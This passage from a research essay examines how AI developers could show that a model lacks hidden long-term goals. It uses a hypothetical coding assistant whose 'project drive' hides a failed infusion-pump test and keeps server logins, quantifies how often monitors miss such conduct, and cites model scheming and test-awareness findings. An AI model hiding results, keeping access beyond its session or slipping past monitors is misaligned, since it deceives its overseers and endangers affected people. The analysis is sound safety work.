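**Unknown context-dependent misalignment.** The project drive belongs in this category if it leads the assistant to do something severely harmful. Anthropic gives weaker versions of the same four reasons, and adds that current models aren't capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right. It is less confident in this claim than in the one about pervasive misalignment, and the report's limitations section says some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true but finds the arguments for it weak and based mostly on experience so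 far.

The claim about covert capabilities is also less useful here. If the assistant can't hide its motives, a test that activates the project drive will probably reveal it, but tests that don't activate the drive won't.

Anthropic expects safeguards to prevent most of the harm. For reversible damage, its argument about repeated attempts has four steps: the model makes several attempts, some happen where monitors can see them, a monitor notices at least one, and staff fix the problem. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four hold about 66% of the time. Anthropic makes this argument mainly about use within the company. For customers' use, it says only that safeguards are somewhat likely to work, and argues that a catastrophe is less likely there to begin with.

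### Why the rating rose

In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary that had described the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low" when its assessment was "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised the assessment to "low". Anthropic explained in September that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. It had discovered that its methods could miss serious misconduct, though it hadn't found a dangerous long-term goal.

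Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low". Zvi, who was inclined to say "medium", pointed out that the company rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk could hardly be lower than that. Zvi also objected to the eight pathways, because a developer that prepares for eight listed dangers has shown little about how it would handle a ninth it hadn't prepared for.

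Outsiders have had limited ways to check these judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

None of Anthropic's three documents rules out long-term goals in themselves. In August, the company counted a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. That definition would allow a project drive that only improved documentation but not one that hid an infusion pump's double dose, though the harm from the double dose might be too small to count as catastrophic. A correct assessment of catastrophic risk can therefore still give a hospital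 little reason to trust the assistant.

Other developers' claims are mostly not about their models' goals. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another leading company. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, a claim about capabilities rather than goals. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployment come closer to a claim about activation frequency, but they count visible misbehaviour without identifying the goals behind it.

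### A limit on how often long-term drives are active

If a developer can't show that long-term drives are absent, it could claim that they are rare. For the coding assistant, a limit on how often they appear is useful only if it is measured solely on inputs that offer a real opportunity for serious harm. By the rule of three, testing about 300 representative inputs of this kind and finding no long-term drives would support a limit of 1%.

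In the earlier example, the project drive is active on 5% of such inputs. If examiners always recognised it when active, the chance of 300 clean tests would be about one in five million. If it visibly affected the assistant's behaviour only one time in 50 when active, that chance would be 74%. The quality of the evidence therefore depends more on recognising the drive than on running more tests, and paired tests that vary only next year's outcomes would help most.

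People disagree about how reassuring it is that an AI system rarely has unintended goals. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether most existential risk from AI comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that very rarely do. RohanS thinks the risk from misalignment could exceed 10% even if every AI did roughly what its developers and users intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that consistently misaligned systems account for most of the risk, but that rare misalignment makes us significantly more likely to end up with them. On either view, a developer that claims a drive is rare also has to give some reason to expect it to stay rare.

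### A limit for each type of harm

A developer could instead claim that the assistant won't cause more than a stated amount of a particular harm, without saying which goals it has. Anthropic already does something similar when it assesses its eight pathways separately.

The advantage is that much of the evidence can come from outside the model. Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps has the assistant run 1,000 safety tests a year, and ten of them fail. A separate test rig repeats every test and catches 99% of the failures that the assistant hides. Even if the assistant hid all ten, the expected number that went unnoticed would be

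10 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.1

or one every ten years. Nobody has to find the project drive or agree on whether it counts as a goal.

This works only if the assistant can't influence the rig. The 99% no longer applies if the assistant wrote the rig's software, or if the same people skip both checks when a deadline is close. The company also has to think of the harm in advance. A limit on hidden test results doesn't cover an assistant that keeps server logins, and even many small limits may miss the harm that occurs. Still, for harms that someone can name and check for, this is the claim a developer could best support today.

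### An exclusion for named uses

The strict reading is easier to defend if it applies only to some uses. For example, a developer might claim that the assistant has no long-term drives when it fixes a single bug in under an hour, with a person in the conversation and no access after the session ends.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes a related distinction between safe inputs and dangerous inputs, on which an AI could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith's plan for controlling an AI's motivations starts by making sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. The plan must eventually extend to dangerous inputs, whereas a developer making a restricted claim could keep the model away from them.

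The developer could support the claim with tests drawn only from the named use, which take few resources to run and are easy to make realistic. It could also enforce the boundary by ending sessions after an hour, deleting the assistant's notes and cancelling its logins. These limits would keep the project drive from being triggered, and would make any long-term drive less dangerous because the assistant would have little time, memory or access with which to act on it.

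Customers would lose large unattended projects, which may be the use they value most. They would also have a reason to get around the limits, perhaps by splitting a large project into hundreds of one-hour sessions that share a folder. If one in 10,000 of ten million daily sessions were a large unattended project, and the controls blocked 99% of them, ten a day would still get through. The claim also remains unproven for triggers that can appear within the named use, such as a mention of a lighthouse in a request for a bug fix.

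### A check that continues after release

Each of these claims could become false as people use the model in new ways or as copies of it influence one another. A developer could therefore date its claim and promise to repeat the check and withdraw the model if it fails.

The evidence would come from real sessions, in which the trigger occurs naturally. Anthropic's experience suggests that searching these sessions is feasible but easy to get wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as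 web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those.

No sign as simple as a web address would show that an assistant cares about what happens next year. A first scan for the project drive would have to look for indirect signs, such as unused logins that the assistant never gave back, or tests that ran but don't appear in its reports. Staff could then rerun the suspicious sessions with different long-term consequences.

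Routine monitoring has similar gaps. As Zvi describes Anthropic's system, one monitor reads a quarter of the common coding sessions in which the model might take an impactful action. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week. Suppose the project drive is active ten times a day, the monitor sees a quarter of those sessions and recognises one in ten, and 40% of its warnings survive the second stage. Then

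10 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.1

so a correct warning would reach staff about once every ten days, after around 100 activations.

That may be soon enough for misconduct that people can undo, as long as the drive isn't spreading. If its frequency grew by 20% a day, ten daily activations would become about 36 after a week and nearly 2,400 after a month, so the checks have to be frequent relative to the speed of any spread. Even frequent checks can't help with a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens, so this claim is better as an addition to the others than as a replacement.

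### A character that holds in every context

A different approach is to give the model good motives strong enough to govern its behaviour even when a bad drive is active. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to have traits such as honesty, warmth and curiosity, and tried to make them extend to new situations as they would in an "idealized wise and morally serious human". In February, the company cited the apparent success of this training as evidence that the model had no coherent misaligned goals.

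In the model of weighted drives, the developer would have to show that honesty outweighs the project drive wherever the project drive is active. If honesty weakened on large unattended projects, as the rule-following drive did in the earlier example, the assistant would hide the failed test.

The obvious objection is that this brings back the problem exclusions were supposed to avoid, because the developer again has to show that good goals are present, including on the rare inputs that are hardest to test. One reply is that the model doesn't need good goals in general. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For the assistant, it might be enough to show that it reports results honestly and gives up access when asked. An examiner can test both in any session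 without knowing what might trigger a competing drive, although the tests would still have to include large unattended projects.

There is already some reason to doubt that current models behave the same way everywhere. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

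Traits that hold in every context can also cause problems. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that guardrails strong enough to resist every attempt at misuse embed values deeply in a model, and can make it behave badly towards anything remotely connected to what it is forbidden to do. This is one person's interpretation of one incident, but it suggests that training a trait into every context could create context-dependent misalignment.

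A stable character also conflicts with ruling out long-term goals. A wise and morally serious person cares about what happens next year, and a model that shared this concern would have beyond-episode goals on a large share of its inputs. It would fail the strict reading and probably the frequency reading. The developer would then have to argue that good long-term goals won't lead to deception. That isn't guaranteed, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes schemed to protect animal welfare.
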